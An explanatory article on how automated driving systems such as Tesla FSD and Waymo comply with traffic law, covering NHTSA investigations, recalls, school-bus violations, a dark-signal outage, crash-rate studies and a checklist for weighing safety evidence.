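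A supervised car's record can't show how the software would drive alone, because the driver corrects some of its errors. Suppose the software tries to run 1 red light in 10,000 and the driver brakes in time in 95% of these cases. The car then runs 1 red light in 200,000, but the same software without a driver would run 20 times as many. A driver can also cause a violation by pressing the accelerator while the system is on.

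### The inquiry into Tesla and red lights

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened inquiry PE25012 on 7 October 2025. Its opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. It lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. The table shows the main types of behaviour, and some reports describe more than one.

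| Behaviour | Complaints | Company crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a red light, stopping incompletely or showing the wrong light state | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

In all six company reports about red lights, the Tesla entered the junction on red and collided with other vehicles. Four of these crashes caused injuries. At least some of the cars had stopped completely before entering the junction, so late braking can't explain those cases. The software might have misread the light, matched the wrong light to the lane or responded to neighbouring cars, but NHTSA has not said which.

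Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the problem might be repeatable. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix it there, but the document does not describe the fix. Correcting a map entry would help only at that junction, while improving the software that matches lights to lanes could also help at junctions with a similar layout.

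The 58 reports do not give a failure rate, because the 2.88 million vehicles include cars whose owners rarely use FSD, and many drivers who stop a violation never report it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent to Tesla on 3 December, asks for the missing exposure data, including monthly miles with FSD engaged. By then NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 company crash reports and 4 media reports.

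For each crash, NHTSA also requested a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It asked what light state the system detected, whether this conflicted with the map, what the system planned to do and what the driver did. Together, these entries could help locate the fault:

| Light state in the log | Planned response | Driver's action | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, though the light was red | Go | None | Perception, or the link between light and lane |
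| Red | Go | None | The policy or a driving rule |
| Red | Stop | Pressed the accelerator | The driver |
| Red | Stop | None | The controls or brakes |

Even the second row would not be enough to identify a training fault. The cause could be a flawed reward, copied human behaviour or an overriding rule, and engineers would need to change one of these and replay the same approach to tell which.

NHTSA is examining both the software's choice at the light and whether FSD's unexpected manoeuvres leave the driver enough warning and time to intervene, because at Level 2 the driver remains responsible for obeying traffic law. It asked Tesla to assess this warning and time for each crash, assuming an attentive driver.

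Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but the company asked for more time, citing the Christmas holidays and two other large NHTSA requests. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (January 2026), a keyword search had left Tesla with 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day. A memo of 4 March extended the deadline for the answers on tests and software changes to 13 April and limited those answers to versions labelled FSD (Supervised). The response may therefore omit changes to the earlier Beta versions.

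In the latest known step, a memo of 20 March 2026, NHTSA gave Tesla until 17 April to finish the crash timelines. PE25012 was then still a preliminary evaluation, and NHTSA had neither found a defect nor cleared the system.

### The separate inquiry into poor visibility

News reports can easily confuse PE25012 with another investigation of FSD, which NHTSA opened in October 2024 to examine how the system handles sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In March 2026 NHTSA raised that investigation to an engineering analysis (EA26002), a more advanced stage than PE25012 has reached. The analysis examines whether the software detects when its cameras can no longer see well enough and whether it alerts the driver in time (NHTSA, 2026).

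Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the investigation covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. Tesla updated the detection software after the death, but further analysis found that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA warned that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting.

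Tesla was still answering questions in this inquiry in August 2026, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The upgrade shows that regulators can investigate a specific part of the system, in this case the software that checks its cameras. It does not mean that NHTSA has confirmed the red-light allegations.

### A stop-sign death and a school-zone petition

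On 6 July 2025 a Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and struck a car turning left, killing its driver, 82-year-old Stephen Field. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched the crash to a report Tesla had filed with NHTSA, in which it marked the driver-assistance system "Verified Engaged". The crash happened three months before PE25012 opened, but the link became public only in September 2026.

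The match shows that an assistance system was on, but it doesn't explain why the car failed to stop. Tesla must report a Level 2 crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, and a car at 14 m/s covers 420 m in that time. The public needs the full log to learn whether the software detected the sign and whether the driver pressed a pedal.

Redaction also hides which software was in use. In another fatal crash from the same investigation, Electrek, the electric-vehicle news site that published Lambert's article, found that Tesla had withheld the crash description and software version, so the public file didn't show whether the driver was using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older assistance system. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three further matches and the same difficulty with redacted records.

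In the school-zone case, a petitioner asked NHTSA on 23 September 2026 to investigate claims that Tesla's driverless Robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents, with no crashes, and estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles. Lambert (2026) notes in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that the fleet estimate may include registered cars that are not in service.

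The table separates allegations in these cases from what vehicle data and officials have established. It adds a crash in Fairfield, California, described in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

| Case | Allegation or statement | Public vehicle data | Official position |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey stop sign, July 2025 | Software may have contributed | Assistance system engaged | Police say the car failed to stop; no published finding on the software |
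| Fairfield patrol car, October 2026 | Driver says he was asleep with FSD on | None | Police footage shows the car entering a closed road; FSD use unconfirmed |
| School zones, 2026 petition | Robotaxis exceed active limits | None; the petitioner supplied three videos | NHTSA must grant or deny the petition by about 21 January 2027 |

Granting the petition would start a formal investigation but would not prove the allegation. The videos could still show a pattern, but to confirm each violation NHTSA would need the posted limit, when it applied and the car's measured speed.

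### Waymo and stopped school buses

When a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, the law generally requires approaching drivers to stop and wait. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car, which had no safety driver, driving around such a bus. According to NHTSA's opening document for inquiry PE25013, the car stopped first, then turned in front of the bus and passed close to children getting off.

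In ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, a Waymo spokesperson initially says that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children.

The later recall document described a different problem. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. After the car stopped, the software could classify it as blocking the bus and move it on, according to the passage quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. It is unclear from the passage whether engineers wrote a rule that put making way ahead of waiting or the policy learned to do so, so the recall is not evidence of a reinforcement learning failure.

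The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo had updated them all by 17 November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says the update made the cars better than human drivers in this situation. Waymo reported no injuries from these violations.

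The school district in Austin, Texas, disputed that the problem was solved. It had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them in November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district said those five came after Waymo's software updates. The district wrote its letter on 20 November, only three days after Waymo finished updating the fleet, so whether all five cars had the new software depends on the dates of the violations and the version each car was running.

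A violation on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. According to preliminary findings by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car passed the bus. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports these findings and adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus.

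The software's request for help may have been reasonable, but by proceeding on the assistant's wrong answer, the car lost the protection that stopping had provided. More driving practice for the policy would not correct that answer. Waymo could show assistants a clearer view, ask a second person, or keep the car stopped while its own sensors still detect flashing lights.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo had declared the update complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is some evidence of progress, but the period includes the summer school holidays, and a car can pass a bus without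 being cited.

The exposure figure needed to calculate a violation rate is again missing. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and outperform human drivers. If "thousands" means 3,000, then 19 violations over 13 weeks would be about 1 in 2,000 encounters. But the 19 violations come from one city and the encounters from the whole country, so the true rate could be much higher. Many encounters may also involve buses without active signals, when there is no stop rule to violate.

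### Dark signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. In its account of the outage, Waymo said that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that replies took too long and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

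Waiting too long for help at a traffic light is the opposite error to running a red light. Each request for help might be sensible on its own, but a power cut can lead hundreds of cars to request help at once. If remote assistants can answer 20 requests a minute and 60 arrive, the queue grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes, a new request has 400 ahead of it and waits 20 minutes. Testing one car at one unpowered traffic light would not reveal this problem.

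Waymo temporarily suspended its service and said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. That changes what information the software has and how readily it requests help, but not necessarily how the policy drives through the junction.

### Crash rates over 56.7 million miles

Waymo's strongest safety evidence concerns crashes, not traffic violations. In a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), a team at Waymo, compared the crash rate over 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025 with an estimated rate for human drivers. They adjusted the human rate to match the same areas and similar vehicles and roads.

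The result closest to signal compliance is for crashes between vehicles at junctions:

| Outcome at junctions | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Any airbag deployment | 91% | 76% to 98% |

Over the distance in which human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes of this kind, Waymo's cars would have had an estimated 4 or so, with an interval of roughly 1 to 13. Even the upper end is a large improvement. But the interval covers only chance variation, so the estimate could still be wrong if the human baseline is poor.

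The human baseline deserves the most scrutiny. It includes drunk and tired drivers, and older cars with fewer safety features. That is a fair comparison if robotaxis replace average trips, but a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Police also miss many minor human crashes, so researchers have to estimate them, while driverless operators report theirs under federal rules. Waymo supplied the mileage and its employees did the analysis, although outsiders can check the crash reports.

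The study also covers too few miles to settle the risk of death. By the calculation used earlier for red lights, even 56.7 million miles without a death would show only that the rate was below about 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles. The overall American rate is about 1.2.

Waymo has since claimed similar reductions over more driving. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports the company's figures of 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with pedestrian injuries, and says two independent analyses supported Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. The article also describes the school-bus violations, which are compatible with those figures because illegally passing a bus without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash.

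Tesla's published comparisons have drawn stronger criticism. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and argued that Tesla had used misleading and incomplete statistics to promote FSD. Comparing supervised Teslas with driverless Waymos would also be a problem, because human drivers prevent some of the Teslas' crashes.

### What regulators require

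American federal rules set no pass mark, such as the 300,000 clean encounters calculated earlier, for stopping at red lights. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos* (2025) explains that NHTSA does not approve driving systems before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and seek a recall afterwards.

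Companies must report certain crashes under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, which covers both Level 2 assistance and driverless systems. The order does not cover a car that runs a red light without crashing, so NHTSA may learn about it only from a complaint, a video or a specific request to the company.

The reports also vary in quality. NHTSA warns that companies have sometimes labelled Level 2 systems as driverless and driverless systems as Level 2. Tesla used to withhold the descriptions of all its driverless crashes, but Electrek reported in May 2026 that the company had released all 17. Electrek concluded from them that the software was not at fault in most of the crashes.

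State traffic law still applies to every car. With FSD (Supervised), the human driver is responsible for stopping. For driverless cars, a California law lets police issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer from July 2026, so they can record a violation when there is no driver to fine. None of these rules requires or forbids reinforcement learning, or specifies how to reward a car's behavior at a red light.

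### A checklist for road evidence

These questions apply to a company's safety claim as well as to a report of a violation.

1. **How much exposure was there?** As in simulated tests, the useful rate is violations per red light met, not per mile. For school buses, only encounters with active signals should count.
2. **Who could intervene?** A useful report separates violations that a driver prevented, violations that the driver caused, and cases in which a remote assistant gave an instruction. A low crash rate with a supervising driver is evidence about the driver and software together.
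3. **Which software was running?** The report should give the version on the car at the time, not the newest version available. If a company releases an update halfway through a study, the average may describe neither version well.
4. **What did the rules require the company to report?** Crash reports omit violations without a crash, and public complaints depend on someone noticing. A rise in reports after news coverage may reflect more reporting, more driving or worse software.
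5. **What did the fix change?** A new light detector changes perception, retraining changes the policy, and a ban on moving while a bus has its lights on changes a rule. The company should replay the original failures, test similar cases that engineers did not use to develop the fix, and check for new needless stops.
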